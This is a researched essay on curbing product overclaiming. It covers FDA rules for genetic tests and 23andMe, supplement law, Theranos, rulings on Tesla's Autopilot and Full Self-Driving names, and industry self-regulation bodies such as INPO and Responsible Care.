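When a variant is rare, most positive results from even a very accurate genetic test are false, as with the polygraph in a search for spies. If one person in 1,000 is a carrier, only about 9 per cent of the positive results from a 99 per cent accurate test are correct. Under the rule for carrier tests, the eCFR's *§ 866.5940 Autosomal recessive carrier screening gene mutation detection system*, the report must say that a positive result may be false if fewer than half of the positive results in a population would be correct. If fewer than 5 per cent would be correct, it must say that the result is "very likely to be incorrect".

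The controls have weak points. For a rare variant, a company may need only three samples from people who carry it, and a test that was right 80 per cent of the time would get all three right about half the time. The FDA partly compensates by requiring companies to include the device's general error rate in some calculations. The link between a variant and a disease must also be statistically significant, but it can be small, so a variant that raised someone's risk from 10 to 12 per cent could qualify.

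Later tests faced less review. A company needs clearance for its first genetic risk test but can then add most others without review if it follows the FDA's controls, according to the agency's *Direct-to-Consumer Tests*. Carrier tests need no review. RAPS's *DTC Genetic Health Risk Tests Exempted* reports one objection, that a single review would not keep scientifically invalid tests off the market. The FDA thought the controls were sufficient, but it still required review of tests for cancer risk and drug response, which had worried it most in 2013.

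A genetic test can mislead people even after the FDA has reviewed it. The BRCA report that the FDA authorised in 2018 covers only three variants, which are most common among Ashkenazi Jews. Most people with a harmful BRCA variant have a different one, which the report would not detect.

### Did the order keep useful information from customers?

Robert Green and Nita Farahany argued in *Nature* in 2014 that the FDA was overcautious, because studies had found that customers seldom reacted badly to their results. An expert quoted in BioNews' *FDA approves home genetic tests for 10 diseases* said the potential for distress was "much, much smaller than was anticipated". The critics' best example is the BRCA test. In 2013 Uta Francke and colleagues at 23andMe interviewed 32 customers who had learned from the company that they carried a harmful BRCA variant. Most had not expected it, and none reported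 extreme anxiety. Some people who would have learned in 2014 that they carried such a variant did not, and a few may have developed cancers that they could have prevented.

That is a real drawback, but it applies to a small part of what 23andMe was selling. Its BRCA test looked for well-studied variants with large effects, while many of its other reports made the kind of prediction on which the four companies the GAO investigated had disagreed. The fact that customers reacted calmly to their results is not evidence that those predictions were right. An expert told the GAO that if such results did change behaviour, they would also encourage bad habits in people who learned that their risk was low.

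The order also let 23andMe go on selling ancestry reports and uninterpreted genetic data, which customers could take to other websites for a medical interpretation the FDA had not checked. The agency could have limited this problem by letting 23andMe keep selling its best-supported reports while it finished its studies, although this was harder to arrange because the company had not communicated with the agency since May.

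### How supplement sellers won

Some of the DNA companies that the GAO investigated also sold supplements, and at least four claimed that they could use a customer's DNA to create personalised ones that would cure diseases. It is illegal to promise that a supplement will cure a disease, but a seller can make a weaker claim without approval.

The FDA had spent decades trying to regulate supplements more strictly. *Overview of Federal Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (Hegefeld, 2000) describes how it tried one legal category after another. In 1973 the agency classed most vitamins and minerals as drugs if they exceeded 150 per cent of the recommended daily amount, but Congress took that power away in 1976. The agency then argued that an ingredient in a capsule was a food additive, which meant its maker had to prove it was safe. A federal appeals court rejected this "Alice-in-Wonderland approach"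 in a 1993 case about blackcurrant oil.

In 1989, supplements containing the amino acid L-tryptophan caused at least 1,500 cases of a painful muscle and blood disorder, and 38 people died. Investigators traced the outbreak mainly to one manufacturer, so the industry could treat it as a case of contamination. Unlike the elixir deaths of 1937, the outbreak did not lead to premarket approval.

It did encourage the FDA to be stricter. Under a 1990 law on food labels, the agency decided to allow a health claim for a supplement only if "significant scientific agreement" supported it. Congress had asked the agency to examine ten claims, and the agency rejected nearly all of them. It accepted that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis and, later, that folic acid helps prevent certain birth defects.

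Sellers responded with a publicity campaign. Sports Illustrated's *The FDA's Burden* (2009) describes a commercial in which FDA agents handcuffed the actor Mel Gibson for possessing vitamins. The FDA wanted to control labels and claims, not to arrest customers, so the industry was exaggerating the threat of regulation as well as the benefits of its products. The legal magazine CCBJ reports more than 2.5 million letters to Congress, while *USA Regulatory Story* (2021), an account on a supplement trade association's website, mentions hundreds of thousands of people. Congress passed the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act unanimously in October 1994.

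### What the 1994 Act lets sellers say

The Act treats supplements as a kind of food, so manufacturers do not have to prove that a product is safe or effective before they sell it, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Dietary supplements* (2017) explains. If an ingredient was not on the American market before 15 October 1994, manufacturers generally have to give the FDA 75 days' notice and some evidence of safety. The agency has to prove that a product is unsafe before removing it on that ground.

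Sellers may say how a supplement affects the structure or function of the body, but not that it treats a disease. For example, they may say that it "helps maintain cholesterol levels that are already within the normal range", but not that it "lowers cholesterol". Sellers must have evidence for the claims they make and notify the FDA within 30 days of first making them, but they do not have to submit the evidence. The label must state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product "is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease".

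Many buyers do not seem to understand this. In a 2002 Harris poll, 59 per cent of Americans thought that a government agency had to approve supplements before sale. In a 2015 review of research in *Health Affairs*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that the disclaimer did not reliably communicate what Congress intended. Even a buyer who understands the disclaimer learns only that the FDA has not checked the claim, which does not help them decide whether it is true.

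The supplement market has grown from about 4,000 products in 1994 to more than 125,000 in 2024, according to *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology*. The best-known harm came from ephedra, a herbal stimulant that companies sold for weight loss and energy. The FDA banned it in 2004, after reports linking it to more than 150 deaths, and defended the ban in court until 2006. *History full circle* (2015) recounts how untested and sometimes unsafe stimulants then replaced it. *Dietary supplements in the USA*, a commentary on federal court cases between 2010 and 2019, describes supplements that contained steroids, weight-loss drugs and medicines for erectile dysfunction.

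In 2015 Andrew Geller and colleagues estimated that supplements send about 23,000 Americans a year to emergency departments. This is a small fraction of the number for medicines. The Act's greater harm may be the money people spend on products that do nothing, but nobody can measure that spending accurately while so many claims remain untested.

### Theranos and the single-laboratory exception

Elizabeth Holmes founded the blood-testing company Theranos in 2003. The company claimed that it could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and from 2013 it sold tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies. But according to a 2018 complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Theranos's own machine performed only about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered. Theranos ran most of the others on machines from established manufacturers, some of which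 it had modified for small samples.

A company that sells a new blood-testing machine to hospitals generally needs the FDA's permission. Theranos avoided this by keeping its machines in its own laboratory. The FDA had claimed authority since 1976 over "laboratory-developed tests", which a single laboratory designs and runs, but it had generally chosen not to enforce its device rules against them. Under a separate 1988 law, other federal officials inspect laboratories' staff, equipment and quality control, but they do not approve each test before sale. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company in October 2015, recounts in *Bad Blood* that Theranos showed an inspector the room with the commercial machines but not the room with its own.

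Outsiders could check Theranos's results once they tried. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York sent 60 healthy adults to Theranos and two large competitors, and reported in 2016 that Theranos returned results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the others. That year the company cancelled two years of results from its own machine, and regulators revoked its California laboratory's licence. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. A second jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of defrauding investors and patients.

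### The rule that a court struck down

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out its leniency towards laboratory-developed tests over four years. It argued that in 1976 most of these were simple tests that hospitals ran for their own patients, whereas large companies now sold complex ones nationwide. It also had evidence of poor quality, since 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories for emergency authorisation of molecular COVID-19 tests had problems with the test's design or validation. The rule spared some legitimate uses. For example, it did not require premarket review for tests already on sale, or for many that a hospital made for its own patients because no approved test met their needs.

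The Theranos scandal was an obvious argument for the rule but probably didn't cause it, since the FDA had published a similar plan in 2014, a year before the company was exposed. The agency shelved that plan in 2016, and a bill to settle the question failed in Congress in 2022.

Laboratory associations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Sean Jordan, struck the rule down. He held that a device is a physical product, while a laboratory's test is a professional service, and that Congress had provided for the regulation of laboratories in the 1988 law. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulations. As of 2026, laboratories can therefore still sell most new tests through doctors without FDA review. The FDA warns that it has typically not independently confirmed that such tests are accurate or medically meaningful.

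### What separated the three markets

The FDA's legal authority over genetic tests was weaker than it looks in hindsight. A laboratory also processed 23andMe's samples, but the FDA held that its leniency toward laboratory tests did not extend to those sold directly to consumers. 23andMe preferred to cooperate and never challenged this in court, which gave the FDA some of its power in 2013. If the company had sued, the argument that won in 2025 might have helped it, although its saliva kit was clearly a physical product.

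23andMe also had few allies. Most of its roughly half a million customers had no reason to buy a second test, whereas people who take supplements buy them repeatedly. The laboratories had well-organised allies in hospitals and among pathologists, who could point to tests for rare diseases that no manufacturer would find profitable, and this made them more sympathetic opponents than Theranos would have been.

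Genetic tests were also the easiest to regulate without a ban, because the FDA could rule on each claim separately. It could authorise a report on Bloom syndrome while continuing to forbid one on warfarin. The FDA can review blood tests individually too, and in 2015 it cleared one Theranos test, for a herpes virus, but nobody had required the company to submit its other tests.

Supplement claims are harder to test, partly because the 1994 Act encourages vague ones. A trial of about 3,000 older Americans found in 2008 that the herb ginkgo did not prevent dementia, and in 2009 that it did not slow memory decline. A seller who writes "prevents dementia" on a bottle of ginkgo is making an illegal drug claim that the trial contradicts, but one who writes "supports memory" needs no approval and can object that the trial tested a different dose in older people.

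## Can rules about product names and advertising curb overclaiming?

Supplement sellers responded to a rule about wording by choosing vaguer words. Driver assistance is a better test of such rules, because "self-driving" has a fairly precise meaning and officials can check whether a car drives itself. Regulators have made Tesla drop or qualify its most misleading product names while its technology stayed on sale. But nobody seems to have shown that the new names make people drive more carefully, and the rules hardly cover what executives say about the future.

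### Driver assistance and self-driving

Engineers sort automated driving into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car watches the road itself, and the driver must take over only if the system fails or asks for help. A Level 4 car needs no driver within certain limits, such as a city centre, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

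Tesla has sold Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving since 2016. In its customers' cars, both are Level 2 systems, which means the driver has to watch the road however well the car drives. Full Self-Driving can navigate on nearly all roads, and MotorTrend called it the best driver-assistance system on the market in January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Tesla Autopilot*. Good performance can make a misleading name more dangerous, because a driver who has gone hundreds of miles without trouble sees less reason to keep watching.

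### What drivers infer from a name

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone. It announced the results in June 2019 and published them in full as *What's in a name* (2020). Interviewers told each driver the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, but not the makes of car, and asked whether particular behaviours would be safe while using each system.

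In a survey about driver assistance systems, 48 per cent of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The figure was 33 per cent for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 21 per cent for Traffic Jam Assist, which Audi and Acura sold, according to Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*. About 800 people answered for each name, so chance cannot explain gaps that large. The name mattered less for harmless behaviour. Talking to a passenger seemed safe to 68 per cent of those asked about Autopilot and 61 per cent of those asked about Traffic Jam Assist, according to IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022).

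People guessed what the systems could do from their names, overestimating some and underestimating others. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, yet fewer than 30 per cent of people thought that was safe to do.

The survey has two important limits. Many respondents probably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's product and answered from what they had heard about Tesla rather than from the word alone. The survey measured beliefs about systems that most respondents had never used, not how they drove.

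### California's case against Tesla

Safety groups had complained about the name before the survey. In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) wrote that the DMV and the FTC had failed to act on the groups' 2018 request, and that three Americans had died since then because of Tesla's misleading claims.

In 2022 California passed a law forbidding manufacturers and dealers to name or market a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the car can drive itself. The DMV, which licenses car makers and dealers, had begun its case against Tesla under older rules against misleading advertising before the law took effect in 2023. The state could therefore probably have acted years earlier, without the new law.

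The DMV objected to the product names and to a sentence Tesla had used on its website since May 2021. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla wrote that its system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". No car with these features could do that, either when Tesla published the claim or when the DMV ruled.

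Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found both names misleading. Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California* quotes her reasoning that a reasonable consumer would probably believe a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a driver's constant attention. Of "Autopilot", she wrote that Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek (2026).

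Cox proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales.

Tesla met the deadline. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, having already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla also stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, and began selling Full Self-Driving by subscription at $99 a month.

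Tesla never had to stop selling cars, so the DMV achieved its aim with almost no disruption to legitimate use. Oddly, though, Tesla gave up the more ambiguous of its two names and kept the one with the stronger literal meaning, followed by a word in brackets that contradicts it.

### Britain's list of protected words

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two criminal offences. The first is using a protected term to promote a vehicle to users when the government has not authorised that vehicle as self-driving. Ministers, rather than judges, decide which terms are protected, and they have chosen eight, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous". The second covers any commercial communication, whatever its wording, that is likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally.

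Neither offence is in force yet. Ministers laid the list before Parliament in July 2026, and the period for objections ended on 17 October. Both offences take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026).

The Act avoids the argument that took up so much time in California. For the purposes of the second offence, courts must assume that a vehicle without authorisation cannot drive itself, so a company cannot defend an advertisement by arguing that its car drives very well. In effect, Britain requires premarket approval to call a car "self-driving", but not to sell driver assistance under a name that doesn't imply the car drives itself.

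Legislators also tried to allow accurate descriptions of single features. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) explains that a maker may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", for example, as long as the advertisement does not suggest that the whole car drives itself. The second offence is meant to cover terms that are not on the list. Officials expect to use it for "robotaxi" and "AI driver", and it would also have to cover "Autopilot".

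The law allows severe penalties. A court can impose an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison, and directors who consented to the offence, or whose neglect led to it, are guilty too. Britain's competition authority can also use general consumer law to fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first.

The minister responsible gave public confidence in automated vehicles as one reason for the rules, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). This argument depends on the industry's shared reputation, since a crash in a car wrongly called "self-driving" also hurts the firms whose cars do drive themselves.

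Tesla has already changed its British marketing. In October 2026 it started calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, and TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that the change also covers Britain. The British deadline may have helped, but the clearest pressure came from officials who could keep the product off the road. Dutch regulators approved a restricted version in April 2026 while stressing that a car with it "is not self-driving", and Tesla also needed approval in other countries. Germany's transport minister wanted to allow the system quickly but called its name "somewhat misleading". Tesla still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

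### China's limits after a fatal crash

China acted faster than California or Britain, and did so after a fatal crash. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three university students. The driver-assistance system had been in control until a few seconds before the impact, when it warned of an obstacle and the driver took over.

Within three weeks the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned car makers to a meeting. It told them to describe their Level 2 systems as assisted driving, not to advertise with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving", and to stop testing unfinished driving software on customers. In September it proposed compulsory technical standards for these systems.

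The crash explains the timing, since car makers had been competing to advertise "smart driving" for some time without such limits. But officials evidently put advertising on the ministry's list because they thought the claims had encouraged drivers to rely too much on the systems. It is not publicly established that the driver in Anhui had believed any advertisement.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla sued the DMV on 13 February 2026 to overturn the ruling, four days before the department announced that the company had complied. Tesla says it never advertised either system as fully autonomous and repeatedly warned customers against misuse, according to Briefly's *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds*. The IIHS acknowledged in 2019 that the manual clearly called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature", but said this message had not reached everyone (Lahucik, 2019,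 *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety*). People learn a product's name long before they open its manual, if they ever do. Tesla's sentence about "no action required" also contradicted the warnings.

Tesla also argues that the DMV never proved any consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The DMV had relied on the company's website, emails and social media posts, and on user complaints. A survey of buyers would have been better evidence. But Cox asked what a reasonable consumer would believe, and that test, like the FTC's, does not require proof of actual confusion.

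Owners know more than the general public about Autopilot's limits, but a survey published by the IIHS in 2022 contradicts Tesla's claim that they understand them. The survey covered about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems. It found that 42 per cent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 53 per cent of Super Cruise users and 12 per cent of ProPilot Assist users. The results also weaken the case against Tesla's product name, because Super Cruise users were more complacent even though that system's name is much less suggestive. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that experience may shape their beliefs more than any name does.

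The U.S. Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so Tesla's free-speech argument also requires it to show that the names did not mislead. Tesla would struggle to defend the names as puffery, because anyone can check whether a car drives itself.

Finally, Tesla complained that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports. That is a fair criticism of the DMV, but it is a poor defence of the names because they did not become more accurate over those years.

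### The Benavides verdict

Marketing can also cost a company money after someone is hurt. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

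In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misrepresented what it could do. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and the verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal Autopilot crash.

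The jury had to decide whether the car was defective and whether Tesla had adequately warned drivers, not whether any advertisement was illegal. The marketing mattered because a driver who has heard that a car almost drives itself needs a stronger warning. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla answered that he alone was to blame and that he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

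Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

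If the verdict stands, it will give car makers a reason to consider the overall impression their marketing creates, which a list of forbidden words does not. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and a company cannot tell from the damages which of its statements went too far.

### Did new names or better monitoring do more?

The 2018 survey is good evidence that names affect what people expect from a system they have not used. There is much less evidence about whether names affect how people drive. No well-known study compares the same drivers before and after a name change, and Tesla's name changes in 2026 are too recent to show up in crash statistics. Tesla also changed its products and prices at about the same time, so the effect of the name will be hard to isolate.

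Monitoring influences drivers' behaviour more directly. A car can check for hands on the wheel or track the driver's gaze with a camera, then sound an alarm or switch the system off. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, after the federal road safety regulator found that Autopilot's checks on drivers were not always strong enough to prevent misuse. Tesla updated the cars' software to make warnings more prominent. In April 2024 the regulator reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the update were still crashing.

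Drivers can learn to avoid a monitoring system's alarms without paying attention. In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 people new to Autopilot drove more than 12,000 miles with it. They soon learned to respond to the first reminder, before the alarms got stronger, but they looked away and did other things more often just before and after the reminders.

Driver monitoring is still the more promising way to prevent crashes, because it can help even drivers who understand the system. McGee might have reached for his phone whatever the software was called, but a camera could have detected that he was no longer looking at the road. A naming rule is better suited to protecting buyers and honest competitors. It also costs very little, so regulators can adopt both.

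### Forecasts and other claims outside the rules

Elon Musk has predicted since 2013 that Tesla would achieve full autonomy within one to three years. Rules on product names do not cover such forecasts. Even the broader British offence concerns confusion about whether a vehicle "is capable" of driving itself, so it may not cover a statement that a vehicle will be capable next year, particularly if the speaker is addressing investors. Forecasts probably do less than product names to make drivers careless, but they can persuade people to pay thousands of dollars for a feature they do not receive.

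Tesla's website stated that cars sold from October 2016 had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. Some Californian customers allege that this was false and led them to pay extra for software that does not work. A district judge let thousands of them sue together, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 16 October 2026 because the customers could not show that all of them had seen the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was true. The customers can still sue individually, but few people will pay a lawyer to recover the price of one car's software.

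## When has an industry policed its own claims successfully?

Buyers need someone else to check what sellers say when a lawsuit costs more than the product did. Some industries have set up their own bodies to do this, and leading AI labs founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Industry self-policing has a mixed record. American nuclear operators probably made their plants safer by inspecting one another, but chemical companies that joined their industry's best-known programme did not cut pollution faster than those outside it. Two bodies that review advertising, one run by doctors and one by the advertising industry, have got companies to change or drop claims.

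| Body | Who checks | What companies must reveal | What happens to violators | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association's drug council (1905) | Doctors and scientists | A drug's ingredients and the evidence for it | They cannot advertise in the association's journal | The medical profession |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (1979) | Its own inspectors and staff from other power companies | Almost everything about how a plant runs, in confidence | Bad grades in front of their peers and higher insurance premiums | The federal nuclear regulator and an insurer |
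| Responsible Care (US programme, 1989) | The companies themselves, joined by outside auditors from 2005 | A yearly self-assessment | Expulsion in theory | The chemical industry's trade association |
| National Advertising Division (1971) | Its own lawyers | The evidence for a disputed claim | Publicity and referral to the FTC | The FTC |

### How doctors controlled drug advertising

In 1905, when Adams was exposing patent medicines in *Collier's*, doctors' journals were advertising them. Only a few of some 250 medical journals refused the advertisements, according to a history published by the University of Pittsburgh. That year the American Medical Association (AMA) set up its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry. Fishbein explains in *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* that the council's main job was to advise the editor of the association's journal, so that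 the journal would advertise only products "of known composition and established merit".

A manufacturer that wanted the council's approval for a drug had to disclose its ingredients, stop advertising it to the public and drop claims that the evidence did not support. The American Medical Association also published the council's reports and its laboratory's analyses, and collected them in *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines*, which reached at least nine editions. The council was therefore asking whether drugs worked more than fifty years before Congress required companies to prove it.

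The American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry had no legal power, so a firm like the maker of Liquozone could ignore it and keep advertising in newspapers. But it did influence companies that needed doctors to prescribe their drugs. Doctors were judging another industry's claims, so this was not strictly self-regulation.

The council's independence weakened as the association came to need the advertisers' money. George Simmons, the journal's editor until 1924, had compared working with drug advertisers to Faust's deal with the devil. Under his successor, Morris Fishbein, drug advertising paid for a growing share of the association's expenses, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. In 1955 the association stopped awarding its seal of acceptance to drugs. A few years later it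 opposed Kefauver's proposal to make companies prove that their drugs worked, although its own council had once asked advertisers for similar proof.

### The study that compared reactors with meteors

The nuclear industry began to police itself after an accident. Before the accident, a government study had made reactors look very safe. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1972 to direct this study of reactor accidents. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. A new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had taken over the regulatory work by then and published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

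No American commercial reactor of the kind the team studied had melted down, so they had to calculate the probability of a meltdown. They started with a possible failure, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They estimated how often each system would fail from records of pumps, valves and human errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. The core then melts in this way once in 100,000 years. But multiplying the two is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same earthquake or careless repair can cause both, a meltdown is much more likely.

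The team estimated that each reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per year. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, that meant one meltdown every 200 years, and most meltdowns would kill nobody. The executive summary put an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car crash. It also said that a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed that many.

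These comparisons counted only people who died soon after the accident. The summary gave cancers separately. For accidents with a one in a million chance per reactor each year, it predicted fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades, for a total of several thousand. The comparison with meteors therefore left out most of the harm. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* simplified the finding further on television, describing it as the chance of any "serious nuclear accident", although the study had put the chance of a meltdown at one in 200 a year.

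After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the regulator asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Rasmussen's team had said its probabilities were accurate to within about a factor of five. The reviewers objected that the data were often too thin to support this, that the team could not properly measure failures with a common cause, and that it had evaded some good criticisms of its draft. Lewis said the executive summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

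On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In 1975 it had called the study "soundly based and impressive work". But it kept the method, which the reviewers had praised, and wanted to use it more to compare designs and find weak points. A regulator had overstated the precision of the numbers and made exaggerated comparisons on the industry's behalf.

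### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years by then (Wallace, 2011, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*). If the true rate was one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having one so soon was only about 2 per cent. The accident did not refute that estimate, but it gave people good reason to doubt it. The study was more accurate about the consequences, predicting that a typical meltdown would kill nobody. Its technical chapters had also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important risks, which is roughly what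 went wrong.

The Three Mile Island accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, counts 100 reactors cancelled afterward, although utilities had already cancelled some because of rising costs.

### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The best account of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which examined it in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry.

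INPO inspected each nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks there and several more weeks preparing and writing up the results. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry but could not come from the company under inspection. The team watched how operators handled simulated emergencies and studied everything from maintenance to management.

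INPO then graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At the conference dinner, in front of everyone, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

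INPO does not publish the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer can see them and charges well-graded plants less. If a company left INPO, the insurer's board would soon discuss withdrawing its cover. INPO also tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it finds serious problems. From December 1984 its inspectors reported dangerous conditions at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where workers were sleeping on the job. The regulator eventually shut the plant. When the owner submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel that INPO had convened condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

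### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Plants improved. Wallace reports that in the 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns annually. By 2011 a typical plant produced 91 per cent and had no such shutdowns in a typical year. Workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

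It is harder to know how much of this INPO caused. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and later changes in the electricity market rewarded plants that ran without interruption. Every utility joined INPO, so there were no similar American plants outside it for comparison. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a company can raise it by postponing repairs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) describes a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and credited it with fewer unplanned shutdowns. But that result depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

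Peach Bottom is better evidence that INPO could influence a company that resisted it, since INPO's inspectors found the problem and the company's bosses lost their jobs. But critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, say that INPO has not inspected every plant rigorously enough and has a conflict of interest because the industry pays for it.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

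In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls showing that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The companies therefore shared a reputation, much as the nuclear operators did.

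Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress and sent the results to the association, which had not expelled anyone for falling short. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can punish one another.

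King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's reported emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, so membership was no sign of a clean company. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. Members improved more slowly in one statistical model, and at no clearly different rate in another that allowed for lasting differences between firms.

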